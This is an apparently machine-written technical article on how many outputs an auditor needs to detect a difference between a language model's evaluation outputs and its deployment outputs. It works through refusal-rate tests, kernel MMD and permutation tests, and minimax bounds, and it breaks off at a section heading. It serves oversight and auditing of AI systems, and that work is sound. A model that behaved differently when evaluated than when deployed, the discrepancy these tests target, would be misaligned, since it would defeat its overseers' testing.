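# How many samples it takes to detect a difference between a model's evaluation outputs and its deployment outputs

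## What does it mean to detect a difference between evaluation and deployment outputs?

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure that uses a sample from each of two populations to decide whether the populations are the same. It is useful to people who evaluate language models because they collect a model's outputs on a battery of tests before release, but care about its outputs on the questions and tasks that users bring afterwards. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists what is required to draw conclusions about the second set of outputs from the first. The requirements near the top of the list include enough data to separate a signal from sampling noise, and test inputs that represent the inputs of real use. If the outputs in the two settings do differ, how many from each are needed to detect the difference?

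For this purpose, a language model is a random map from prompts to outputs. It generates an output by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, so sending the same prompt twice usually gives two different outputs. Each prompt x therefore has a distribution of outputs y, written M(y | x). Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) mention in *Model Equality Testing* that the Llama 3 models draw each token from 128,256 options and that users often ask for 250 tokens, which allows roughly 10 to the power 1,277 outputs. Almost all of these have negligible probability, but nobody can list the ones that don't.

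Prompts are random too. Write T(x) for the share of test prompts that are x, and U(x) for the share of user prompts that are x. Drawing a prompt and then a reply gives two distributions over outputs:

P(y) = Σₓ T(x) M(y | x)  (evaluation)

Q(y) = Σₓ U(x) M(y | x)  (deployment)

P and Q can differ because the prompts differ, or because the model answers the same prompt differently in the two settings, in which case M in the second line differs from M in the first. Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether companies that host a model serve it unaltered. They could rule out the first possibility by sending identical prompts to both sides, but someone comparing evaluation with deployment usually can't do this.

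The standard theory also assumes that the outputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution and doesn't depend on the others. Ten replies to a single prompt, or ten turns of one conversation, are not ten independent draws from P. If the developer updates the model halfway through collection, the draws are no longer identically distributed.

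### Two hypotheses and two errors

The null hypothesis is P = Q, and the alternative is P ≠ Q. A test computes a statistic that grows with the discrepancy between the two samples, and rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic passes a threshold. It may reject the null hypothesis when P = Q (a type I error, or false alarm), or fail to reject it when P ≠ Q (a type II error, or miss). *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions of level and power. A test has level α if its false-alarm probability is at most α whatever the common distribution is. It has power 1 − β against a class of alternatives if its miss probability is at most β for every pair of distributions in the class.

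Raising a test's threshold makes false alarms rarer but misses more common. For a given test and a given difference, only more data can reduce both error rates. A test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time has level 0.05 and power 0.05, so a test whose power is close to its level α is little better than rejecting at random.

The hypothesis that P = Q exactly is almost certainly false here, because no test suite exactly matches real user traffic. With enough outputs, a good test will reject it even when the difference is too small to matter. Computer scientists address this with tolerant tests, which accept differences up to a stated size and test only for larger ones. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) classifies the test of Gao and colleagues as non-tolerant. P = Q remains the usual null hypothesis because it is simple, and because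 a sample too small to reject it is normally too small to test anything finer. But rejecting it shows only that some difference exists, not how large the difference is.

### How far apart are P and Q?

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. An event is any set of outputs, such as all refusals or all replies longer than 500 words. If a model refuses 10% of the time in evaluation and 15% in deployment, and we sort its outputs into refusals and everything else, then P is (0.10, 0.90), Q is (0.15, 0.85), and the total variation distance is 0.05. For any number of categories, the distance equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the category probabilities, which here is ½ (0.05 + 0.05).

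L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Here that is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.071. With two categories, the L2 distance is always √2 times the total variation distance, but with many categories it can be much smaller. For example, if P and Q spread over 1,000 categories, with Q higher by 0.0001 in half of them and lower by 0.0001 in the other half, the total variation distance is still 0.05, but the L2 distance is about 0.003. A reported gap of 0.05 is therefore ambiguous unless the report names the distance.

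Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, prefer total variation because it is easy to interpret. If the total variation distance between evaluation and deployment outputs is 0.01, the rate of any behaviour, including one nobody has thought of, differs by at most one percentage point between them. L2 distance has no such interpretation, but it matters because many modern two-sample tests rest on a kernel-based distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) show in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* that, for categories, MMD with the simplest kernel reduces to L2 distance.

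### Why the question needs a smallest difference

Suppose an auditor plans to collect 1,000 outputs per side, and Q is identical to P except that one output in 100,000 is a new kind of failure. With probability 0.99999 to the power 1,000, about 99%, the deployment sample contains none of these failures and is then an ordinary sample from P. A test with a 5% false positive rate therefore cannot have power above roughly 0.05 + 0.01 = 6%. The same limit applies to an auditor with 100,000 outputs if the failure occurs once in ten million. For any n, some Q is too close to P to detect reliably, so no finite number of outputs is enough to detect every possible difference.

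Gretton and colleagues describe a harder case, in which each draw from Q is a random pick from a fixed pool of 10,000 outputs that were themselves drawn from P. If an auditor takes 100 outputs from Q, the chance that they are 100 different members of the pool is about 61%, slightly below the paper's stated bound of 0.63. When that happens, the sample is equivalent to 100 fresh draws from P. With a pool of a million, the chance rises to 99.5%. Yet if P hardly ever produces the same text twice, all of Q's probability is on texts that together have almost no probability under P, so the total variation distance is close to 1, its maximum.

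Specifying the size of the difference is therefore necessary but not always sufficient. Balakrishnan and Wasserman report that, for continuous data, no test has more than trivial power against all alternatives beyond a given total variation distance without a further assumption, such as smooth densities. To say how many samples are needed, one must specify either a distance and a class of distributions that excludes constructions like the pool, or a distance under which such constructions count as small differences.

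*Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (Hagrass and Sriperumbudur, 2026) defines the minimax separation rate roughly as follows. The definition takes as given a class of pairs (P, Q), a distance, a test level and a tolerated miss probability. The rate is the smallest Δ, as a function of the sample size n, for which some test of that level keeps its miss probability within the tolerance for every pair in the class that is at least Δ apart. It is called "minimax" because it describes how the best test performs on the hardest pair. Both the rate and the test that attains it can change with the class or the distance.

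*Test without Trust* (2018) defines sample complexity as the minimum number of samples that suffices in the worst case at a given distance. The curve that gives the separation, or smallest detectable gap, for a fixed budget of n samples also gives the sample complexity for a fixed gap. If the separation falls like 1/√n, the number of samples needed grows like one over the gap squared. If it falls only like n to the power −1/4, the number grows like one over the gap to the fourth power.

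Two habits of this literature can mislead a practical reader. First, computer scientists usually ask for a success probability of 2/3 rather than a level of 5% and a power of 80%. The figure 2/3 is arbitrary, and *Test without Trust* notes that one can raise it to 1 − δ by multiplying the number of samples by a factor of order log(1/δ). Second, results are stated as rates, which leave out constants. A rate shows how the required number of samples grows, but calculating that number requires a specific test and actual values.

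### A yes/no behaviour, worked in full

The simplest case is a behaviour that each output either shows or doesn't, such as refusal. If a model refuses at rate p in evaluation and q in deployment, an auditor can collect n outputs from each and compare the observed refusal rates. The observed difference varies from sample to sample around the true difference, with a standard error of √(V/n), where V = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

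If the true rates are equal, the observed difference strays more than 1.960 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time, so 1.960 standard errors is the threshold for α = 0.05. For 80% power the true gap has to lie a further 0.842 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.842 standard errors below its mean 20% of the time. (Both values are in the table of conventional values in the *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for medical researchers.) The gap must therefore be 1.960 + 0.842 = 2.802 standard errors. Squaring and solving for n, with unrounded values, gives

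n = 7.849 × V / (p − q)²

For rates of 10% and 15%, V is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so n is about 683 per side. At that size the standard error is 1.8 percentage points and the threshold is 3.5 points. The true gap of 5 points exceeds the threshold by 1.5 points, and this margin gives the test its power. The *Statistical primer* uses a slightly different formula, which pools the two rates when setting the threshold, and gets 686.

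| Refusal rate in deployment, against 10% in evaluation | V | Outputs per side |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2500 | 196 |
| 15% | 0.2175 | 683 |
| 12% | 0.1956 | 3,838 |
| 11% | 0.1879 | 14,748 |
| 10.1% | 0.1808 | about 1.42 million |

The required number of outputs follows an inverse-square law because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n. Detecting half the gap requires about four times as many outputs, and detecting a tenth of the gap requires about a hundred times as many. V also changes slightly with the rates, so going from 15% to 11%, which cuts the gap to a fifth, multiplies the number by 21.6 rather than 25. The scaling is closer to an exact inverse square near 50%, where V barely changes. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from a research unit in Cambridge, gives 95 per group for 50% against 70% and 389 for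 50% against 60%.

The formula can also be solved for the smallest difference that a given sample size can detect. With 1,000 outputs per side, an auditor can detect a rise from 10% to about 14.1%, and with 10,000, a rise to about 11.2%. Demanding more certainty changes the constant in the formula but not how the sample size scales with the difference. Detecting 10% against 15% at α = 0.01 with 90% power takes about 1,295 outputs per side, not quite double the number needed at the earlier settings.

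The figure of 683 also depends on knowing that the rate is near 10%. V is largest when both rates are close to one half, so an auditor who wants to detect any five-point difference, whatever the base rate, has to plan for 47.5% against 52.5%. That takes about 1,566 outputs per side, which corresponds to the worst-case sample complexity.

### What a refusal count leaves out

The total variation distance between P and Q is the difference in the probability they give to a single event, that the output is one Q produces more often than P. The best yes/no question for scoring outputs is therefore whether this event occurred. It would expose the whole distance, and the calculation above would give the number of outputs needed, a few hundred or a few thousand, which is practical to collect. But using this question requires already knowing how P and Q differ, and any other question exposes a smaller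 gap or none.

Gao and colleagues point out that a test that records only whether an automatic grader passes each answer will detect a change in accuracy, but P and Q can differ even when their pass rates are the same. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* lists token usage, response style and writing quality as differences that similar correctness can hide. Kaur notes that a stricter judge that flags borderline replies counts a different event, so it measures a different rate even if the model hasn't changed.

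Scoring more behaviours lets auditors detect more kinds of difference, but only in the behaviours they chose to score. An auditor who checks twenty behaviours, and divides the 5% allowance for false alarms equally among them, needs about 1,300 outputs per side to catch a move from 10% to 15% in any one of them, compared with 683 when checking only one. Comparing the texts word for word covers more than a fixed list, but it can also detect differences that may not matter to anyone. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) points out that two replies can have different probabilities and yet give the same treatment recommendation.

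In evaluation, a model might refuse 10% of requests, comply with a safety warning in 60% and comply without one in 30%. In deployment, it might still refuse 10% but comply with a warning in only 30% and without one in 60%. The total variation distance is 0.30, six times that of the earlier example. Because the refusal rate is unchanged, an auditor who counts only refusals will report a difference 5% of the time, by false alarm, at any sample size. Detecting the difference by counting warnings would require 44 outputs per side, according to the Cambridge table.

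## How does a kernel two-sample test work?

A kernel two-sample test needs only a score for how similar any two outputs are, not a list of behaviours to count. If P = Q, an evaluation output and a deployment output are, on average, as similar as two evaluation outputs or two deployment outputs. The test checks for a departure from this. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2006) introduced the test, and the 2012 paper develops it in full.

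### From a kernel to a distance

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores the similarity of two outputs. The score must equal the dot product of φ(x) and φ(y) for some feature map φ, a function that turns each output into a list of numbers. The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. For example, if a kernel multiplies the lengths of two replies, its feature map turns each reply into a list with one entry, the reply's length.

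The indicator kernel returns 1 if two outputs match and 0 otherwise. If an auditor sorts outputs into refusals and everything else, the kernel's feature map sends a refusal to (1, 0) and any other output to (0, 1). The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), applies to outputs represented as vectors and falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the vectors move apart. Its feature lists are infinitely long, but nobody has to write them out because the test uses only their dot products.

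The mean embedding of a distribution is its average feature vector, μ_P = E[φ(x)] for x drawn from P. With the indicator kernel, the running example has μ_P = (0.10, 0.90) and μ_Q = (0.15, 0.85), which are just the category probabilities. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the straight-line distance between the two embeddings:

MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

Squaring this distance and multiplying out, as in (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b², gives three expected similarities:

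MMD² = E k(x, x′) − 2 E k(x, y) + E k(y, y′)

Here x and x′ are independent evaluation outputs, and y and y′ are independent deployment outputs. The formula no longer contains the feature map.

In the running example, two evaluation outputs match with probability 0.10² + 0.90² = 0.82, and two deployment outputs match with probability 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745. An evaluation output matches a deployment output with probability 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.78. So MMD² = 0.82 − 2 × 0.78 + 0.745 = 0.005. This equals 2(0.05)², the square of the L2 distance of 0.071 from the previous section.

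The word "maximum" in MMD comes from an equivalent definition. Suppose an auditor scores every output with a function f and compares the average scores for evaluation and deployment. MMD is the largest gap that any f can produce, if f must be a weighted sum of the kernel's features and the squared weights sum to at most 1. Gretton and colleagues call the f that produces this gap the witness function. Its value at an output t is proportional to E k(x, t) − E k(y, t), so it is high for outputs typical of evaluation and low for outputs typical of deployment. An auditor who has found a difference can sort the outputs by this score and read those at both ends.

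Total variation distance is also the largest gap between a function's averages under the two distributions, but taken over every function with values between 0 and 1. This is why total variation is close to 1 for the pool of 10,000 outputs from the previous section, while MMD is small. With any kernel whose scores lie between 0 and 1, the average feature vector of 10,000 draws from P is typically within about 1/√10,000 = 0.01 of μ_P.

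### Differences that a kernel can miss

A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when P = Q. The kernel that multiplies lengths isn't characteristic, because its MMD is the difference between the average lengths, and very different sets of replies can have the same average length. A polynomial kernel of degree two compares means and variances, but Gretton and colleagues note that it can't distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance that differ only in how heavy their tails are. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic for distributions over vectors. But if text is first converted to vectors, the guarantee covers only differences that remain after the conversion.

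The indicator kernel is also characteristic, for any set of categories, because its MMD, the L2 distance, is zero only if P and Q give every category the same probability. But a characteristic kernel guarantees only that MMD isn't zero when P and Q differ, and MMD can still be very small. If an auditor applies the indicator kernel to whole texts and no two collected texts are identical, every similarity is zero and so is the estimate, however different P and Q are. A Gaussian kernel with a very small σ has the same problem. With a very large σ, every pair scores close to 1 and the three averages nearly cancel.

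Hagrass and Sriperumbudur describe the general pattern by splitting the difference between P and Q into components, from broad to fine. MMD² is a weighted sum of the squared components, and the weights shrink towards zero as the components get finer. A difference confined to fine detail can therefore be large in total variation but tiny in MMD. Choosing a kernel largely means choosing these weights, which a later section covers.

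### Estimating MMD from two samples

P and Q are unknown, so the test replaces each expected similarity with an average over the collected outputs. With n outputs per side, the estimate of MMD² is

T = 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/n² Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first sum runs over all n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different evaluation outputs and measures how alike evaluation outputs are. The second does the same for deployment outputs. The third runs over all n² pairs of one evaluation output and one deployment output.

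The first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j because an output matches itself whatever the distribution. In the running example, including these pairs would raise the expected estimate by 0.435/n. With 100 outputs per side that is 0.00435, nearly as large as the 0.005 that the auditor wants to measure. Without them, T is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples is exactly MMD². T can also be negative, because its average is zero when P = Q and so it must fall below zero in some samples.

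Suppose an auditor collects four outputs each from evaluation and deployment and sorts them into refusals, compliance with a warning and compliance without one. The evaluation sample has three outputs with a warning and one refusal. The deployment sample has three outputs without a warning and one refusal. Within each sample, 6 of the 12 ordered pairs match, so the first two terms are 0.5 each. Of the 16 pairs across the samples, only the pair of refusals matches, so the third term is 2 × 1/16 = 0.125. The estimate is T = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

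### Why the threshold has no simple formula

Whether 0.875 is large depends on how much T varies when P = Q. With the indicator kernel and two categories, T equals 2(p̂ − q̂)², where p̂ and q̂ are the observed refusal rates, minus a small correction that makes it unbiased. The observed gap is the true gap d plus a sampling error e, and e shrinks like 1/√n. Therefore

2(p̂ − q̂)² = 2d² + 4de + 2e²

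If d = 0, only 2e² is left, and it shrinks like 1/n. If d is a fixed nonzero gap, the largest random term is 4de, which shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n. With 683 outputs per side, T has a standard deviation of about 0.0007 if both refusal rates are 10%, and about 0.0036 if they are 10% and 15%.

The same split occurs with any kernel. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022) explain in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test* that T is "degenerate" under the null hypothesis, P = Q. Any single output then has the same expected similarity to a fresh evaluation output as to a fresh deployment output, so its contribution cancels and only chance patterns among pairs remain. When P ≠ Q, single outputs do contribute, and T behaves like an ordinary average, with a bell-shaped distribution around MMD².

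For the null hypothesis, Gretton and colleagues derive the limiting distribution. With equal sample sizes it is

n T → 2 Σ λₗ (Zₗ² − 1)

The Zₗ are independent standard normal variables. Each Zₗ² has a chi-squared distribution with mean 1, so subtracting 1 centres it at zero. The weights λₗ are the variances of the feature vectors along their principal directions. With two categories there is only one direction, with λ = 2p(1 − p), whereas a Gaussian kernel generally has infinitely many.

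These weights depend on P, which the auditor doesn't know. At 683 outputs per side and α = 0.05, the threshold for 2(p̂ − q̂)² is about 0.0020 if both refusal rates are 10%, and 0.0056 if both are 50%. An auditor who used the higher threshold to be safe would be setting it above 0.005, the value the test is meant to detect. The shape of the statistic's distribution can also change with P. Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax optimality of permutation tests*, simulated a statistic of this type with 100 draws per side from 5, 100 and 10,000 equally likely categories. As the number of categories grew, the distribution became more symmetric and settled on fewer distinct values.

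Gretton and colleagues also give a threshold that is valid for every P. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1 and 683 outputs per side, the threshold is an estimated MMD of 0.187. The true MMD in the running example is only 0.071, so a test with this threshold would almost never detect the change in refusals.

### The permutation test

Auditors can instead get the threshold from the outputs themselves:

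1. Compute T with the real labels and call it T₀.
2. Pool the 2n outputs and shuffle the labels, so that a random n outputs carry the label "evaluation" and the rest carry "deployment".
3. Recompute T with the shuffled labels. Repeat the shuffle until there are B such values, T₁ to T_B.
4. Count how many of the B + 1 values, including T₀ itself, are at least as large as T₀. Divide by B + 1 to get the p-value.
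5. Reject P = Q if the p-value is at most α.

Choi and Kim (2026) use B = 199 in the simulations of *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*. At α = 0.05, a test with B = 199 rejects when at most 10 of the 200 values, including T₀ itself, are at least as large as T₀.

The test has level α at any sample size. Suppose P = Q and the outputs are i.i.d. Given the pooled outputs without their labels, every way of assigning n evaluation labels and n deployment labels is equally likely to be the real one, a property called exchangeability. Each shuffle also picks an assignment uniformly at random. T₀ is therefore drawn the same way as T₁ to T_B, and is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking of all B + 1 values. At most α(B + 1) of these values can rank high enough for a p-value of α or less, so the probability that T₀ is among them is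 at most α.

The argument doesn't rely on a large-n approximation, and it works for any kernel. A poor kernel reduces the test's power but doesn't cause extra false alarms. The proof does require exchangeability. If outputs come in related groups, such as ten replies to one prompt, shuffling them one at a time can break the guarantee, as a later section explains.

With four outputs per side, there are only 70 ways to choose which four carry the evaluation label, so an auditor can list them all instead of shuffling. For the sample with T = 0.875, the list is:

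| Value of T | Number of labellings |
|---|---|
| 0.875 | 4 |
| 0.583 | 12 |
| 0 | 18 |
| −0.292 | 36 |

The values average exactly zero. The real labelling is one of four with the highest value, so the p-value is 4/70, or 0.057, and the test doesn't reject at the 5% level. If all four evaluation replies had included a warning and all four deployment replies had lacked one, only two labellings would have had the highest value, and the p-value would have been 0.029. With three outputs per side there are 20 labellings, and swapping the two groups never changes T, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20. Four per side is therefore the smallest equal sample size at which this test can reject at the 5% level.

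Ties like these push the test's false-alarm rate below its nominal level, α. Chatalic and colleagues restore a rate of exactly α by deciding at random whether to reject when T₀ equals the threshold. Applied to the 70 labellings above, their rule rejects with probability 87.5% when T is 0.875, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4/70 × 0.875, or exactly 5%. With hundreds of outputs and a kernel that takes many values, ties are rare and the correction hardly matters.

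### What faster versions give up

The computation needed for T grows with the square of the number of outputs. With 10,000 outputs per side, there are about 200 million pairs to score, and a test with 200 shuffles computes T 201 times. An auditor can store the similarities and reuse them for every shuffle, but the storage needed grows quadratically too.

Gretton and colleagues propose a faster alternative that divides the data into small separate groups and averages the comparisons within them. Its computation time grows only in proportion to n, but it discards most of the pairs, and its random error shrinks like 1/√n even when P = Q. In the running example with 683 outputs per side, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.02, four times the value of MMD². For language models, generating and collecting outputs may take more resources than comparing them, so the faster computation is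 usually not worth the larger error.

Random Fourier features keep all the outputs and approximate the kernel instead. The method applies to kernels on vectors that depend only on the difference x − y, such as the Gaussian. It picks R random frequencies and represents each output by the sines and cosines at those frequencies, a list of 2R numbers. The estimated MMD is the distance between the average list for the evaluation outputs and the average list for the deployment outputs, and computing it takes one pass over the data. Choi and Kim report that, at a sample size of 500, computing the full statistic once took 0.041 seconds, while the approximation with 200 frequencies took 0.0017 seconds.

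P and Q may agree at all the chosen frequencies and differ elsewhere, in which case the test can miss the difference. Choi and Kim prove that for any fixed number of frequencies R, there are pairs of different distributions against which the power stays close to α, however many outputs the auditor collects. Letting R grow with n, even very slowly, removes the problem. In their simulations, 200 frequencies matched the power of the full test except on high-dimensional Gaussian data, which needed 1,000.

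Chatalic and colleagues use a Nyström approximation, which picks a limited number of "landmark" outputs from the pooled sample and describes every other output by its similarity to them. This requires only a kernel, so it also works for kernels that compare texts directly. The landmarks must come from the pooled sample because choosing them separately from each side would break exchangeability. With enough landmarks, and under a condition on how quickly the kernel's weights λₗ decay, the smallest detectable MMD shrinks at the same rate as for the full test as the sample grows. On simulated particle-physics data, the method performed about as well as random features, with no visible loss of power compared with the full test at sample sizes where running both was feasible.

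The cross-MMD test of Shekhar and colleagues avoids shuffling instead. It splits each sample in two, estimates the witness function from one half of each, and compares the function's average values on the other halves. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard deviation gives a statistic that is approximately standard normal when P = Q, so the threshold at α = 0.05 is always 1.645. The test is hundreds of times faster than one with permutations, though it still compares a quadratic number of pairs. Its false-positive rate matches α only approximately, for large n, and Shekhar and colleagues estimate that it loses power by a factor of about √2. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) also avoids permutations, using a different quadratic-time statistic with a standard normal limit.

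## How many samples are enough when the kernel is fixed in advance?

If the outputs are i.i.d. and an auditor chooses a kernel before seeing them, detecting every pair P and Q whose MMD under that kernel is at least Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² outputs per side. The kernel test succeeds with that many, and no other test can do better by more than a constant factor. The same inverse-square law applies to the refusal count, but here it covers every difference the kernel can detect. For a given Δ, this scaling doesn't depend on the dimension of the data.

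We assume the kernel's scores lie between 0 and 1 to keep the formulas short. If the upper limit is higher than 1, the number of outputs that is enough grows in proportion to it.

### Why order 1/Δ² is enough

The simplest estimate of MMD is the distance between the average feature vector of the evaluation outputs and that of the deployment outputs. Its square is essentially the statistic T, except that it also compares each output with itself. Gretton and colleagues bound the error of this estimate in two steps, given here with one constant tightened.

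The first step bounds the expected error. A feature vector's squared length is k(x, x), which is at most 1. The expected squared distance between the average of n independent feature vectors and their true mean is therefore at most 1/n. Let W be the length of the combined error from the two sides. The expected value of W² is at most 2/n, so the expected value of W is at most √(2/n).

The second step shows that W rarely goes far above its average. Replacing a single output moves one of the two average vectors by at most 2/n, so it changes W by at most 2/n. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function of independent inputs in which no single input matters much, and here it gives

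W ≤ √(2/n) × (1 + √(2 log(1/δ))) with probability at least 1 − δ

By the triangle inequality, the estimated MMD differs from the true MMD by at most W. If P = Q, the true MMD is zero, so the right-hand side with δ = α is a valid threshold. If the true MMD is at least Δ, the estimate is at least Δ − W, and the auditor can bound W by setting δ = β. The test therefore has level α and power 1 − β whenever

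n ≥ (2/Δ²) × (2 + √(2 log(1/α)) + √(2 log(1/β)))²

For α = 0.05 and 80% power, the bound is about 78/Δ². The argument uses the length of the feature vectors but not the number of entries in them, so a Gaussian kernel with infinitely many features gets the same bound as the indicator kernel with two.

An auditor who gets the threshold by shuffling labels needs a different proof, because the threshold then depends on the outputs. Kim and Schrab (2026), in *Differentially Private Permutation Tests*, show that the permutation test detects every MMD above a constant times

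√(max(log(1/α), log(1/β)) / n)

After a shuffle, both groups are random selections from the same pool of outputs, so their average feature vectors are close to the pool's average even when P and Q differ. The distance between the two groups exceeds a constant times √(log(1/α)/n) in only a small fraction of shuffles, so the threshold can't be much higher than that. With high probability, the estimate with the real labels is within a constant times √(log(1/β)/n) of the true MMD, so the test rejects when the true MMD is larger than the sum of these two bounds. The proof requires at least (6/α) log(2/β) shuffles, which is 277 for α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, so that the shuffles drawn represent all possible shuffles well enough.

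Because the error rates enter through logarithms, making them much stricter requires only moderately more outputs. Kim and Schrab note that a simpler proof gives a threshold of order √(1/(nα)). With that threshold, tightening α from 0.05 to 0.0005 would multiply the number of outputs by 100. With the logarithm, the factor is about 2.5, close to the 2.4 that the refusal formula gives.

### What the constants do

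In the running example Δ² is 0.005, so the guarantee of 78/Δ² comes to about 15,600 outputs per side, 23 times the 683 that a refusal count needs. Part of the excess comes from the threshold. The threshold of Gretton and colleagues is

√(2/n) × (1 + √(2 log(1/α)))

which is 3.448 × √(2/n) at α = 0.05. It is called distribution-free because it is the same for every P. It falls to the true MMD of 0.071 only when n reaches about 4,755. Even then the estimate lands above the threshold only about half the time, and 80% power takes about 5,900.

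| Threshold | Outputs per side at which it equals the true gap | Outputs per side for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-free, for T | 1.92 million | 1.96 million |
| Distribution-free, for the estimated MMD | 4,755 | 5,900 |
| Permutation | 336 | 686 |

The permutation figures use a normal approximation. Shuffling pools the two sets of outputs, so 80% power takes 686 outputs, as in the pooled refusal formula, rather than 683. Ties are common with only two categories and can add a few percent to that number. At this sample size, the permutation threshold is an estimated MMD of about 0.050, slightly more than a quarter of the distribution-free threshold.

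Gretton and colleagues explain that their thresholds are conservative because they must hold for the worst possible distribution and rest on bounds rather than on the statistic's actual behaviour. The term √(2/n), for example, covers a P whose outputs are almost never alike, whereas two evaluation outputs in the running example match 82% of the time. The thresholds can also be lowered somewhat without looking at the data. Kim and Schrab prove that, for kernels with no negative scores, replacing one output changes the estimated MMD by at most √2/n rather than 2/n. Using this bound in the same argument lowers 4,755 to about 2,980, which is still nearly nine times the permutation figure.

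The threshold for T, also from Gretton and colleagues, is 4√(log(1/α)/n). It shrinks too slowly as n grows, which is a worse problem than its constant. The threshold shrinks like 1/√n, although T itself shrinks like 1/n when P = Q. Since T estimates the square of MMD, the smallest detectable MMD falls only like n to the power −1/4, and the number of outputs needed grows as 1/Δ⁴. An auditor using this threshold would wrongly conclude that detecting the difference in the running example requires almost two million outputs per side, when only a test with this threshold needs that many.

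### Why fewer won't do

A lower bound has to hold for every possible test. Lucien Le Cam's two-point method proves such a bound with a single pair of distributions that are Δ apart but hard to distinguish using n outputs. Kim and Schrab use it as follows.

The first step is to assume that the auditor knows P, the distribution of evaluation outputs, exactly. This makes the task easier, because an auditor who knows P can generate as many evaluation outputs as any test requires. A task that is impossible with this knowledge is therefore also impossible without it. The auditor now only has to decide whether n deployment outputs came from P.

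Next they choose the pair. Take two possible outputs, a and b, and let P produce each with probability ½. Let Q produce a with probability ½ + h and b with probability ½ − h. The two mean embeddings then differ by h times the difference between φ(a) and φ(b). If each output has similarity 1 to itself, and η stands for 1 − k(a, b), this gives

Δ = MMD(P, Q) = h√(2η)

Now consider any test of level α. The samples that lead it to reject form an event, and this event has probability at most α when the n outputs come from P. When they come from Q, its probability can be higher by at most the total variation distance between whole samples of size n, written TVₙ. The miss probability therefore satisfies

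β ≥ 1 − α − TVₙ

Computing TVₙ directly is awkward, so the proof goes through another measure of difference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is the average of log(Q(y)/P(y)) over outputs y drawn from Q. For independent outputs it adds up, so for a sample of n outputs it is n times the divergence D for one output. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality converts it back into a bound on total variation:

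TVₙ ≤ 1 − ½ exp(−nD)

Combining the last two inequalities gives β ≥ ½ exp(−nD) − α, or, solved for n,

n ≥ log(1/(2(α + β))) / D

For this pair D is at most 4h², which equals 2Δ²/η. Every test that meets the two error rates therefore needs

n ≥ η log(1/(2(α + β))) / (2Δ²)

The required number grows as 1/Δ² here too, which completes the argument.

Suppose a behaviour has a rate of 50% in evaluation and 55% in deployment. With the indicator kernel, η is 1 and Δ² is 0.005, so the lower bound is 70 outputs for α = 0.05 and β = 0.2. Using the exact value of D instead of 4h² raises it to 139. In practice, detecting this difference takes about 780 deployment outputs if P is known and about 1,560 per side if it isn't. The lower bound is therefore several times too low, just as the upper bound is too high. Neither bound is suitable for planning a sample size, but together they determine how the required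 number scales.

Gretton and colleagues had already shown that the smallest MMD their test can detect shrinks like 1/√n. Kim and Schrab add that, under certain conditions, no test improves on this rate. Their upper bound holds for outputs of any kind if the kernel is bounded and the larger sample is at most a fixed number of times the size of the smaller. Their lower bound covers non-constant kernels on vectors, such as the Gaussian, for which the score of x and y depends only on x − y. It assumes that α and β are below 1/5, though they say it is enough for α + β to stay below some constant under ½. The two bounds depend on the error rates in the same way when α and β are of similar size. The two-point calculation needs only two outputs that aren't perfectly similar, so it also works for kernels that compare texts.

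Differential privacy, the main subject of their paper, matters to an auditor whose deployment outputs are users' conversations. A differentially private test adds noise to the statistic so that no single output has much influence on the result. Smaller values of the parameter ξ give more privacy. The smallest detectable MMD is then of order 1/√n or 1/(nξ), whichever is larger. Detecting an MMD of Δ therefore takes on the order of 1/Δ² or 1/(Δξ) samples, whichever is larger, so privacy changes the order of the required sample size only when ξ is smaller than Δ.

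### When one sample is much larger than the other

Evaluation outputs are often easy to generate, while deployment outputs are scarce. The error in the estimated MMD depends on 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the two sample sizes. If outputs vary about equally on both sides, the test is as precise as one with 2n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) outputs on each side. This number is always less than twice the smaller sample size.

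An auditor with 100,000 evaluation outputs and 500 deployment outputs gets about the same precision as one with 995 of each. More evaluation outputs could never raise this above 1,000, but another 500 deployment outputs would raise it to about 1,980. This is why Choi and Kim state the minimax rate as one over the square root of the smaller sample size. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur use the total number of outputs instead, which is equivalent only when the two sizes are comparable. For very unequal samples, Kim and Schrab still prove the 1/√n rate for the permutation test, but they leave open whether the logarithmic dependence on α holds.

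### When only a share of the outputs differs

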